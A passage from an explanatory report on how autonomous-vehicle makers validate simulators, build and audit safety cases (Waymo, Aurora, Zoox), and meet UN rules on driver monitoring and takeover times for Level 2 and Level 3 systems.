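The match is weaker in detail. The method estimated 14 collisions severe enough to injure someone, when there were 10, and about 3 with only property damage, when there were 7. The total also depends on the mix of scenes. The 82 scenes had about four near-crashes for every crash, compared with 15 for every crash in the study's database. If the selected scenes are typical, the method would estimate about 59 collisions for the full set, which contained 33. On a separate set of dashcam videos, mostly of crashes, it estimated 79 collisions when there had been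 131. The method is therefore more convincing for ranking conflicts, so that engineers know which to fix first, than for predicting a crash rate.

### Elephants and tornadoes

Replay is also limited to places the sensors have seen. Engineers can build a three-dimensional scene from a recording and view it from new angles, but the images degrade if the simulated car strays far from the recorded route. Waymo has moved towards simulators that generate what the sensors did not record. In 2021 it introduced SimulationCity, which could create whole journeys, such as a 20-minute ride across San Francisco (Waymo, 2021). *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, February 2026) describes the company's latest simulator, which builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large collection of videos and generates interactive 3D worlds.

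Engineers can control this simulator by specifying the car's movements, changing the layout of the road and the positions of its users, or typing a description. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. The simulator produces both camera images and lidar data, and can convert ordinary dashcam video into the data Waymo's sensors would have recorded in the same place.

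This kind of simulation is a good way to find situations that the driving software can't handle. It is weaker evidence of how often the car will crash, because the simulator has to generate anything that no sensor recorded. If it generates an empty pavement behind a parked van, the car passes a test that it might have failed on the real street. The generated lidar data are a further problem, because Genie was trained on ordinary video. Waymo can compare them with real lidar data on a normal street, but it presumably has no real data from inside a tornado to compare them with.

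Philip Koopman raised a similar concern in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026): "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate such models would lead to deaths. In reply, Waymo cited its low rate of serious crashes on the road. That record is good evidence that Waymo's cars drive well in the conditions they have met, but it doesn't show whether the simulator is accurate in conditions they haven't. Waymo also told Axios that its simulator's realism was at its highest level to date on internal benchmarks, but gave no figure.

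In December 2025 Waymo wrote that no amount of simulation or supervised testing can replicate what its cars encounter when they drive without a human driver. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying this, but Koopman and Cummings would probably agree. Waymo (2026) added in August that driving, simulation and evaluation all need safety governance. Publishing the simulator's measured error would be a useful part of that governance.

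### Is the simulator right?

The most direct check of a simulator is to run the same test with the same software in reality and in simulation. Before each driverless launch, Waymo repeats about 70 of its scenarios on a test track. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track and if, in most tests, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one, meaning it brakes no earlier. Waymo also makes each part of the simulated software run about as slowly as it does in the slowest 5% of cases on the road. Both choices make the simulator more likely to overstate the danger than understate it.

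Just over half of the 13,000 scenarios involve other vehicles, but these track tests don't directly check those collisions. The car must be able to hit the target without hurting anyone, so Waymo can only use soft targets, such as pedestrian and cyclist mannequins.

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, publishes a score of 99.7% for its simulator. To calculate it, the company recreates real drives in simulation, measures how far the simulated truck's path departs from the real one, and subtracts the average relative difference from 100% (Urtasun, 2025, *Simulator realism*). Urtasun, who founded the company, argues convincingly that matching individual drives is better than matching overall statistics. A simulated truck and a real one might brake hard equally often even though the simulated one brakes for pedestrians who aren't there and the real one brakes for scraps of tyre.

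The score is still hard to interpret. If the 0.3% difference is relative to the distance driven, it amounts to 60 centimetres over a 200-metre drive. That hardly matters in a lane change, but it could decide whether a truck stops short of a pedestrian. All five drives Urtasun describes are lane changes and merges, and none involves an emergency. Waabi could address this by reporting a separate score for hard braking. Even so, it has published more than its competitors, and Axios found no comparable figure from any other company.

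Simulated sensor data need particular care, because a simulator that gives the software an error-free list of objects may hide perception failures. Kusano and colleagues found that the car's test performance depends heavily on how realistic these data are. Zoox stages some scenes on a closed course because they are too hard to simulate accurately and too rare to find in its logs.

Engineers also need to check that simulated road users behave like real ones. If real drivers follow a robotaxi one second behind and simulated drivers follow three seconds behind, the simulator will show too few rear-end crashes when the robotaxi brakes suddenly. Engineers can compare the gaps, speeds and response times of simulated drivers with those of recorded drivers, but ordinary driving provides few examples of how people behave in the last second before a crash.

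Companies can also use a simulator's measured errors to correct its results. Suppose engineers measure how close the car comes to other road users on 1,000 real drives, then simulate the same drives and 100,000 others. If the simulated distances are 10 centimetres too large on average for the matched drives, the engineers can subtract 10 centimetres from the average for all the simulated drives. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) refine this method at Nvidia and show how much real driving it saves. If simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.9, about 190 real drives give as precise an average as 1,000 would without simulation. With a correlation of 0.5, engineers would need about 750. The method applies to averages, and Luo and colleagues leave rare, extreme events to other kinds of testing. It can't help much with deaths, since engineers would need real fatal crashes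 to match with simulated ones.

### Testing a car with no steering wheel

Waymo drove millions of miles with a human at the wheel before it began driverless service. Supervised driving tests the real sensors around people who react to the car, and it reveals situations that nobody had anticipated. But it can't directly measure how often the software would crash, because the test driver takes over first. Waymo therefore simulates what would have happened without the takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) includes the collisions predicted by these simulations along with those that actually occurred. Its collision figures therefore depend partly on the simulator's assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted.

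Zoox couldn't test its robotaxi the same way because the vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals for a test driver to use. Zoox vice-president Qi Hommes told Axios that the company had to take "a more analytical simulation, data-based approach". Its risk estimate combines simulations, track tests and driving data with the risks from hardware faults and remote staff. Human drivers supervise each new software version in ordinary vehicles fitted with Zoox's system. Those drives test how the software handles traffic but are less informative about the robotaxi's own brakes and steering, which Zoox has to test separately.

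The analytical approach has the advantage of making Zoox state in advance how often it expects its robotaxis to crash, which a company that only accumulates miles never has to do. But it makes the launch decision depend more on exposure figures and the simulator, and both can be wrong in ways that supervised driving would reveal.

Zoox limited this risk by starting with a small fleet and comparing its results with the predictions. Hommes's confidence in the collision predictions is plausible, because if Zoox had predicted six collisions and its robotaxis had fifteen, the company would know that something was wrong. Zoox's robotaxis have driven too few miles for the company to check its prediction for deaths, which still depends on its model of how often collisions kill people. Outsiders could check the collision predictions if Zoox published them next to the number of collisions that happened.

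## Building the safety case and deciding to release

By the time a new version of the driving software is ready, a company has hazard lists, detector results, simulation scores and reports from test drivers. It organises these results in a safety case, which it uses to decide whether that version may carry passengers without a driver. The company has to update the case and decide again whenever it changes something that affects safety. Zoox calls this decision safety clearance and also requires it for changes to hardware and operations, so a new brake controller or a new procedure for remote staff needs clearance even if the driving software stays the same.

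### A small safety case for a school bus

In the Austin incident, a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop arms out after a remote agent had answered that the bus's signals were not active. A small safety case for that hazard could look like this (all the numbers are invented):

- Claim 1: On the mapped streets of this district, the robotaxi illegally passes no more than 1 in 10,000 stopped school buses.
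  - Claim 1.1: This limit is reasonable. Evidence: bus-camera footage showing how often human drivers pass, and injury records.
  - Claim 1.2: The software, acting alone, passes no more than 1 bus in 20,000. Evidence: 60,000 simulated encounters without an illegal pass, and track tests that check the simulator.
  - Claim 1.3: Wrong answers from remote staff lead to an illegal pass at no more than 1 bus in 20,000. Evidence: logs of past questions, tests of the agents, and tests of a rule that bars the car from passing while its own cameras detect a stop arm.
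  - Claim 1.4: The company will notice if either rate rises. Evidence: a weekly review of recorded bus encounters, and reports from school districts.

The argument is the reasoning that connects the lower claims to the one above. In this case, an illegal pass comes either from the software alone or from a wrong answer by remote staff, and the limits for the two add up to 1 in 10,000. By the formula used earlier for deaths, 60,000 encounters without an illegal pass support a rate of at most 3 ÷ 60,000, or 1 in 20,000, with 95% confidence. If the company had overlooked remote staff and given the software the whole limit, it would have stopped testing after 30,000 encounters.

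For claim 1.3, suppose the car asks about 1 bus in 100, agents get 1 in 10 of those questions wrong, and the rule fails 1 time in 20. Multiplying the three gives 1 in 20,000, which just meets the limit. A critic would question the last figure, because the car asks for help when it can't interpret the scene from its cameras, and the rule depends on the same cameras. If the rule failed half the time in those scenes, the rate would be 1 in 2,000 and claim 1 would be false. The company would then have to improve the rule or the agents' answers, or keep its cars away from school buses.

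Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) distinguishes product evidence, such as these test results, from process evidence, such as an internal audit confirming that staff followed the test procedure. A safety case needs both, because 60,000 clean runs don't show that the system is safe if someone deleted the failures.

### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given use in a given environment. In their 2023 paper on Waymo's safety case, Favarò and colleagues describe the standard as a minimum set of topics to consider. The topics go well beyond driving and include hazards from charging, towing and maintenance. Several parts of the standard also suggest that developers state the limits of their evidence. The school bus tree would be one small part of such a case.

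According to Beuse and Lieu, the standard is meant to ensure that a company thinks thoroughly enough about safety, during design and for the rest of the product's life. An assessor might notice, for example, that a company has never considered how a tow-truck driver will move a robotaxi with no steering wheel. Beuse and Lieu also say the standard emphasises assessments that another assessor could repeat.

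UL 4600 leaves the format of the safety case to the developer. It doesn't set limits such as the 1 in 10,000 in claim 1, so two companies could both follow it with limits that differ by a factor of ten. The standard excludes road tests of prototypes with a human supervising. Aurora was running such tests, so it had to write its own claims about them.

### Waymo's layered, dynamic and credible views

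Favarò and colleagues explain Waymo's safety case from three points of view. One is the layered view, which sorts hazards by where they arise. A blind spot caused by sensor placement is an architectural hazard, driving too close to a cyclist is a behavioural one, and an intruder getting into the car is an operational one.

For behavioural hazards, Waymo also maps what each test method covers. The map records how severe the harm could be, whether the car started the conflict or responded to it, and whether the equipment was working normally. It also records which skill the method tests (obeying traffic law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions) and whether the result concerns single events or overall rates. This makes gaps easier to find. For example, the collision avoidance tests don't cover cases where the Waymo car pulls out in front of a cyclist or its radar has failed, so other methods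 must.

Under the dynamic view, a company assesses safety over time. During development, safety depends on sound engineering. At release, the company can only predict safety, because the new version has not yet driven passengers without a human at the wheel. After release, the company compares its prediction with what happens on the road and becomes more or less confident as a result.

The credible view is Waymo's method for judging the safety case itself, called the Case Credibility Assessment. Reviewers work from the top down to assess whether each acceptance criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria together are enough. They work from the bottom up to assess whether the evidence is rigorous and covers the right conditions. They also check that employees follow the procedures the case describes.

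Waymo has to justify using an attentive driver as its standard for collision avoidance, and then show that its 13,000 scenarios adequately test whether the car meets that standard. Kusano and colleagues describe a comparison with earlier service areas that provides part of the evidence.

Waymo writes its safety case in ordinary language and sets it out in tables. The tables list each argument and its evidence, with one column for limitations and another for counterarguments, where staff must explain why they rejected the alternatives. Favarò and colleagues write that the quality of the argument does not establish whether the driving system is good or bad.

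### Twelve criteria and a Safety Board

Waymo reviews each release against twelve acceptance criteria, which Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues published in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025).

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards, their causes and whether the safeguards work |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
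| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its requirements, and the risk from any it doesn't meet |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that others start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
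| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | All results involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Situations likely to injure someone badly, and how often new kinds turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
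| Field safety | How well the company finds and handles problems in service |

Some of these criteria measure how well the car drives, while others measure whether people have finished tasks such as deciding what to do about every bug the review covers.

At Waymo, each method has an owner who proposes a target and later reports the result. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and recommends a decision, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result.

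The board can approve a release with limits. It can leave out a new condition, such as denser fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage and decide how many of those miles each city gets. Suppose the evidence can't rule out a rate of 0.2 serious injuries per million miles. At 10 million miles a month, that would mean two serious injuries a month on average. A cap of 1 million miles a month would reduce the figure to 0.2 while the company finds out whether the true rate is lower. The cap limits the harm from a wrong prediction, but it also makes the early weeks of service partly a test on the public.

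No criterion formally outranks the others, and Favarò and colleagues explain that one failing indicator seldom determines the board's decision, though a single event can. Such events have already blocked entire deployments and restricted services that were running. The board uses judgement to weigh the twelve results together because, in Waymo's view, combining every source of risk into one number is "not currently achievable". The paper includes no targets, so outsiders know what the board looks at but not how bad a result it would accept.

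### Aurora's five principles and 500 claims

Aurora's top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The company divides this claim into five principles. "Proficient" means the vehicle drives safely when everything works, and "fail-safe" means it copes with faults. "Continuously improving" covers finding and fixing problems, and "resilient" covers misuse, cyberattacks and unavoidable events. "Trustworthy" is about the company itself, including its safety culture and how it deals with the public.

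Aurora selects claims from its safety case framework to suit a particular vehicle and use. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims for driving on public roads with a human operator on board, almost 500 without one, and about 550 for driverless trucks that a customer owns and runs. Driverless cases omit claims about hiring and training operators but add others, such as the claim that the truck can bring itself to a safe stop after a fault. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the company had completed several cases for trucks with operators and was close to finishing its first driverless one, which covered only the route between Dallas and Houston.

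Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* explains how the company closes a claim. A team writes down what evidence the claim needs, then collects it. An employee called a Safety Case Lead assesses the evidence and can demand more before closing the claim. At the end of October 2024, Aurora's measure of progress towards closing the driverless case was 97%. If every claim counted equally, about 15 of the 500 were still open, and those may well have been the hardest. The percentage is useful for planning a launch, but the public can learn little from it about the remaining risk.

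Aurora's Safety Review Board, made up of senior leaders and executives, can approve, restrict or postpone an operation. Before the first driverless launch, leaders from the safety, engineering, business, legal and product teams also reviewed the decision, and the chief executive, Chris Urmson, was heavily involved. Aurora rehearsed this process several times. It then planned to start with one empty truck before hauling freight.

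Some of the people making that decision had a strong commercial interest in launching. This is probably unavoidable inside a company, and it is a good reason to bring in an outsider.

### Who audits the case, and who hires the auditor

In June 2026 Edge Case, a safety consultancy, announced the results of a three-month audit of Aurora's safety case. Edge Case reviewed the structure of the whole case and checked a sample of claims that it chose itself. It compared Aurora's work with federal safety guidance, UL 4600, ISO 26262 and industry best practices, and concluded that the case was well structured, substantively in line with best practice and actively maintained.

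This goes further than checking that a procedure exists, because the auditors looked at the evidence behind particular claims. But the announcement omits how many claims they sampled and what weaknesses they found. If 25 of 500 claims had poor evidence and the auditors picked 50 at random, they would have only a 7% chance of missing all 25. If just five claims had poor evidence, the chance of missing them all would be 59%. A random sample of this size is therefore likely to reveal widespread carelessness, but it will probably miss a single bad claim, even one that could lead to a death. Auditors are more likely to find such a claim if they choose the ones with the most serious consequences.

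Aurora hired Edge Case as its auditor, and Urmson sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he has no part in choosing projects and does not review or influence its reports. Companies commonly pay their auditors, but a seat on the auditor's board is a closer tie than most readers would expect of an "independent" auditor. Aurora could answer the concern by publishing the full report.

Waymo hired the German testing company TÜV SÜD, which had also audited Aurora's safety management system. Waymo (2025) reported that the auditors examined how the company writes claims, identifies evidence and manages its safety case programme, and interviewed employees to check that they follow its policies. The programme met an international standard for assurance cases and a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. Aurora contributed to the consortium's recent best practice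 on safety cases, so developers are helping to write the rules that auditors apply to them. Developers know the work best, but they are unlikely to write a rule that their own programmes would fail.

The TÜV SÜD audit is evidence that Waymo has a well-run process for making safety cases, but it doesn't show that the Safety Board's targets are strict enough or that a particular release met them.

### Adding up the risk at Zoox

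Zoox tries to add up all the risk, which Waymo considers unachievable. Qi Hommes, who believes no other company does this, told Axios, "We add all the risk up." Zoox's predicted miles per collision, per injury and per death each combine risk from the driving software, the vehicle's hardware and the operation of the service, including remote assistance.

As with the human benchmark, the arithmetic has to use events per mile. Here is an invented example for injuries:

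| Injuries per million miles | Today | Agents each help more cars | Same staffing change, plus better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Vehicle faults | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Remote assistance | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Miles per injury | 1.67 million | 1.39 million | 1.67 million |
| Meets a target of 1.5 million | Yes | No | Yes |

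The figure for remote assistance comes from multiplying several estimates. If cars ask for help once every 100 miles, they ask 10,000 times in a million miles. If 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, that makes 10 dangerous answers. If 6 in 1,000 of those injure someone, the result is 0.06 injuries per million miles.

Now suppose the company gives each agent more cars to look after, and the agents get tired and make three times as many dangerous mistakes. The total misses the target, so the company can't make the change even though the driving software is the same. The best argument for including operations in the sum is that a company that assessed only its software would have approved the new staffing plan without noticing the extra risk.

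In the last column, better software has brought the total back to 0.60, so the change passes even though remote staff still cause three times as many injuries as before. Many of those injuries could happen around school buses and fire scenes, where cars are most likely to request remote help. A separate limit for each source of risk would catch the increase that a single total can hide.

A total can also look more precise than it is. Zoox can estimate the software's share from simulation and driving data, but it has much less experience of injuries caused by remote staff. If today's true figure for remote assistance were five times the estimate, the total would be 0.84 and the fleet would miss its target by a wide margin. Publishing a range for each row would show how much the total depends on the least certain estimate.

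### Why Zoox also tests rare emergencies

Very rare emergencies barely affect a predicted rate. Suppose a child on a sledge slides into the road once every 100 million miles, and the robotaxi always hits the child. This adds 0.01 injuries per million miles, so the total in the first column rises from 0.60 to 0.61 and still meets the target. An attentive driver might have avoided almost all of these collisions.

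Zoox keeps its separate set of simulated emergencies for this reason. A car that always hit the child would fail those tests, no matter how good its average was. Zoox also tracks near misses and compliance with traffic rules, and follows the ISO 26262 process for its hardware, according to CleanTechnica's reprint of the framework.

These tests can include only the emergencies that someone at Zoox thought of. The robotaxi that drove into the Las Vegas fire scene in June 2026 was presumably running software that had passed clearance. If so, either the tests included no smoke thick enough to expose the weakness, or the robotaxi passed a test that was easier than the real scene.

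### Checking the people who answer the car's questions

Remote assistance is hard to assure because it depends on people who see the road through a video link. Zoox uses STPA and its own operating experience to work out how its remote staff could make a situation dangerous. It then uses those scenarios to design the staff's screens and to train and test the staff.

Remote staff also monitor rides for danger, in addition to answering the car's requests for guidance. In a letter about Zoox's demonstration rides, NHTSA noted that, according to Zoox, remote staff would monitor the operation to keep passengers and the vehicle safe. A complete estimate of risk should therefore include dangers they fail to notice as well as requests they answer wrongly.

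TÜV SÜD reviewed the training and working practices of Waymo's remote staff and spent several days watching them work. In November 2025, Waymo announced that the programme followed the industry's best practice. Two months later, an agent gave the wrong answer in the Austin incident. A well-trained agent can still make a mistake, so one error doesn't discredit the audit, but it shows why a company also needs an error rate, which the audit announcement didn't include.

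A company could measure such a rate without much difficulty by slipping recorded scenes with known answers into the agents' ordinary work. If the agents answered 3,000 of these without a dangerous mistake, the company could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 for scenes of that kind. The test would need realistic video delays and plenty of difficult scenes, because those are the scenes that cars send to agents.

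Waymo says its cars don't rely solely on an agent's advice and stay in control at all times. That would be a strong safeguard if the car could reliably reject bad advice. A safety case should therefore include tests in which agents deliberately give the car bad advice.

Aurora practised remote assistance before it took the last person out of the cab. It first cut the operators in each truck from two to one, so it had to use remote assistance fully while someone on board could still take over.

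### What can stop a release

| | Waymo | Aurora | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can block a release | The combined results of twelve criteria, or one serious event | An open claim, or a decision by the review board | A predicted rate that misses its target, or failure to meet a separate safety requirement |
| Who decides | Safety Board, advised by a steering committee | Safety Review Board and company leaders | Not named in its published summary |
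| How the company combines results | Judgement | All relevant claims must be closed | Addition, plus separate requirements |

Aurora said it would not launch until it had closed its whole safety case. That rule, which looks the strictest, is only as strict as the evidence each team agreed at the start to provide. If the standard for one claim were too low, Aurora could close every claim and still launch a dangerous truck.

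Waymo's board can refuse a release that looks good on average but has a worrying pattern of near misses with cyclists. It can also accept a release that missed a target, and outsiders would never know. Zoox has less room for this kind of discretion because it adds up numbers and compares the total with a target. But outsiders can't see the target, and Zoox's engineers still use judgement when they choose the numbers to add.

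A rough total of the risks is worth calculating, even though Waymo is right that some are too uncertain to add up precisely. It would still show if a staffing change had tripled the injuries from remote assistance. The safest approach would probably combine the methods by requiring the total to meet a published target, setting a limit for each source of risk, and giving a board the power to refuse a release but not to waive the limits.

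### Do safety cases invite people to fool themselves?

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, or looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. As Favarò and colleagues summarise the criticism, developers often build a case after the fact to highlight favourable results. Leveson also objects to the tree diagrams commonly used in safety cases because they treat claims as independent.

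The school bus case has both problems. A team told to support claim 1.2 will naturally look for encounters the car handles well. The tree also puts the software and the remote staff on separate branches, so two teams could each finish a branch without noticing that both branches depend on the same cameras.

Companies can reduce the bias by deciding what counts as success before they see results, as Aurora does when it defines the evidence for each claim. They can also separate the people who write the case from those whose work it describes. At Waymo, certified safety experts who didn't develop or run the test methods write the case. The owners of those methods check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This arrangement is sensible, but everyone involved works for Waymo and knows that the company wants to launch.

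Waymo's column for counterarguments makes staff look for reasons they might be wrong. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, builds this search into the whole argument. Chen and colleagues explain that it allows five kinds of step, all of which the school bus case could use:

- Concretion turns a vague claim into a specific one. "Safe around school buses" becomes "passes no more than 1 in 10,000".
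- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, here the software and the remote staff.
- Calculation combines numbers, as in adding the two limits.
- Substitution replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one. The company replaces a claim about real buses with one about simulated buses.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to test results or other data.

Some steps need a supporting "side claim". For example, the substitution is sound only if the simulated buses are realistic, so the company must state and defend that claim. Anyone can then attach a defeater, or reason for doubt, such as "the rule uses the same cameras that failed to read the scene". The aim is to reach a point where no credible new information would change the conclusion.

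That is a very high standard for a car on an open road, and the method can't guarantee that anyone thinks of the right defeater. A team can also fill its case with objections that are easy to answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias, measuring confidence and managing leftover doubts remain problems even with Assurance 2.0. They propose templates that make developers consider people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment at each phase of the work. These templates would probably have prompted someone to ask about the remote agents, but they wouldn't have shown that an agent would misjudge a school bus.

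Beuse and Lieu argue that governments should not make safety cases compulsory, because companies would then write them to satisfy a regulator and stop using them to examine their own work. That danger is real, but people writing a voluntary case also face pressure to please the managers who are waiting to launch. Outside critics with no stake in the launch would help whether the case is compulsory or voluntary, especially if the company paid them for each serious defeater they found.

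Incidents also help check whether a company's search for counter-evidence is working. When a Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene, some claim in the company's safety case was probably false or missing. Zoox should be able to identify that claim and the evidence its reviewers accepted for it, and say whether anyone had raised smoke as an objection before the release.

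## Assuring cars that still need a driver

Carmakers that sell driver assistance depend on a person much more heavily than robotaxi companies do. A robotaxi company can choose its remote staff, train them and slip test questions into their shifts, but the carmaker's driver is a customer who may be tired or reading a message and may never have opened the manual. At Level 2, the safety case must include the claim that the driver will notice and correct the software's dangerous mistakes in time. The carmaker therefore has to collect evidence about drivers, including how long they look away, how they misuse the system and how quickly they respond. At Level 3, the evidence has to cover the handover from the system to the driver instead.

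### Better software, worse supervision

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles and drivers fail to correct 1 in 1,000 of these, so the car crashes once in 10 million miles. An update reduces the mistakes to one in 100,000 miles. Drivers now see mistakes so rarely that they relax and fail to correct 1 in 50, so the car crashes once in 5 million miles. A company that tested only its software would have approved this update, even though it doubled the crash rate.

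UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, warns that the better a system is, the more drivers tend to trust it and the less they supervise it.

American crash records show that a driver's presence is weak evidence of supervision. NHTSA sorted 467 crashes by type in an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, that it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That count doesn't show that Autopilot made drivers less attentive, since people driving without it also hit things they should have seen.

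### What the car can tell about its driver

Older monitoring systems detect whether the driver is turning the steering wheel slightly. A driver can pass this check with one hand while reading a phone. Newer systems point an infrared camera at the driver's face and estimate which way the head and eyes are pointing.

In 2024 the IIHS published a study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Over more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. Around half came while the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the car to detect. After the first week, drivers let far fewer warnings escalate. They may have learned to watch the road, or only how long they could ignore it. A carmaker that uses falling warning counts as evidence of attention would need video of drivers' eyes to tell the two apart.

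Cameras are better, but it's still unclear how well they work. Popa (2026) reported in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that a US congressman had asked NHTSA whether Tesla's monitoring works. We can't calculate a rate from the 43 cases because nobody knows how many drivers the people filming had passed. But closed eyes should be among the easiest signs for a camera to detect, so even a few confirmed cases would be worth investigating individually.

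UNECE concedes that current driver monitoring also cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", as when someone watches the road while planning dinner. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, bases its main objection to hands-free driving on this limitation. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) argues that a driver whose mind is elsewhere lacks the awareness needed to prevent a crash, even if they are watching the road. A carmaker could test this by having drivers supervise the system for an hour, then staging sudden hazards on a track and measuring which drivers respond in time.

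### The time limits in UN Regulation 171

Regulation 171 applies where countries use UN type approval, including the EU. For a driver who looks away and doesn't look back, its original text sets these outer limits at speeds above 10 km/h:

| What the car must do | Latest time after the driver looks away | Distance covered at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the driver to look at the road | 5 seconds | 153 metres |
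| Intensify the warning with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 244 metres |
| Tell the driver to take control | 13 seconds | 397 metres |
| Begin a safe stop | 18 seconds | 550 metres |

A driver can cover 153 metres without looking at the road before the first warning, and the car could reach a stopped lorry in much less than that. Carmakers can give the warning sooner, and a good safety case would include their reasons for not doing so.

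Under the rules, a glance back at the road must last long enough for the situation, but the fixed minimum is only 0.2 seconds. A driver who repeatedly looked at a phone for 4.9 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 would have their eyes off the road 96% of the time without reaching the five-second limit. UNECE requires carmakers to deal with repeated glances but gives no number, so an outsider needs to ask what each carmaker chose.

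The maker must also list the conditions its system can't handle, identify those the car can't detect, and persuade the authority that these gaps are safe. The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. The authority audits the maker's documents and tests the car on a track and on public roads. The maker must monitor the system once it is in use.

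The original text required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and did not allow the car to start manoeuvres by itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises the amendments that allowed hands-free driving and manoeuvres started by the car. They became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations notice (2025). In January 2026 the UN's working group endorsed a further expansion. ETSC says it would allow the car to overtake without the driver's confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel elsewhere. Another proposal would extend hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h to "highway-like" roads, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) defines as divided roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h and no level crossings or junctions.

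At the January meeting, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier version was safe enough, and Norway's asked a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the chair of the drafting group replied that each round adds new uses and isn't meant to fix safety defects in the last one, which didn't address whether such evidence existed. The chair of the working group said it would welcome safety data from any delegation, which suggests the group had little. Norway also objected that the changes might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The proposal went forward for a vote in June 2026.

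### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, the main kind of Level 3 system. The driver may watch a film but must stay awake. The car must detect at least two signs within the past 30 seconds that the driver is available to take over, such as blinking, a deliberate movement or use of the controls. If it can't, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warnings it must ask them to take over.

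The car then keeps driving while it waits. It has to intensify the request within 4 seconds, and it normally can't begin its emergency stop for 10 seconds. At 95 km/h it covers 264 metres in those 10 seconds, so it has to recognise most of its limits well before it reaches them.

Many drivers can take back control within ten seconds, but some take longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton put 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers facing danger would probably respond faster, but they can also grab the wheel before they understand the scene. A Level 3 safety case therefore has to cover both late and hasty responses. It also has to cover what happens if the car stops because the driver hasn't responded, since a stationary car in a motorway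 lane endangers the people behind it.

During those ten seconds, the car must still avoid collisions. To decide which cut-ins it should be able to handle, Regulation 157 includes a model of a competent and careful driver. Suppose the car is doing 60 km/h and a van doing 30 km/h starts moving into its lane, so that the gap closes at 8.3 metres a second. The model's clock starts when the van has drifted 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane:

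- The model takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 to start braking. The gap shrinks by 9.6 metres.
- It takes 0.6 seconds to reach full braking, at 7.6 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by 4.5 metres.
- It brakes fully until the speeds match, which uses 2.4 metres.

The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 16.5 metres. If the van starts to drift 20 metres ahead and the Level 3 car hits it, the car has done worse than the model driver. At 12 metres the model driver would crash too, so the regulation treats the collision as unpreventable. But a computer that began braking after half a second would need only about 11 metres and would miss the van. The model driver is therefore a reasonable minimum standard for a machine with fast reactions, but too low a standard to aim for. A second model in the regulation brakes gently at first and harder as the gap becomes more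 dangerous, which is closer to how careful people drive.

A car that changes lanes also has to deal with traffic approaching from behind. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* describes an amendment, adopted by 37 votes to none, that limits ordinary automated lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle.

### Mapped motorways, traffic jams and everywhere else

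Carmakers make this assurance problem easier or harder by choosing where the system works.

| System | Level | Where it drives |
|---|---|---|
| GM Super Cruise | 2 | Mapped roads in North America |
| Ford BlueCruise | 2 | Mapped, divided highways |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 2 | Most roads in countries that allow it |
| Navigation-assisted driving from Chinese makers | 2 | Motorways and, on many models, city streets |
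| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | 3 | Mainly German motorways, at up to 95 km/h |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 3 | German motorways, at up to 60 km/h |

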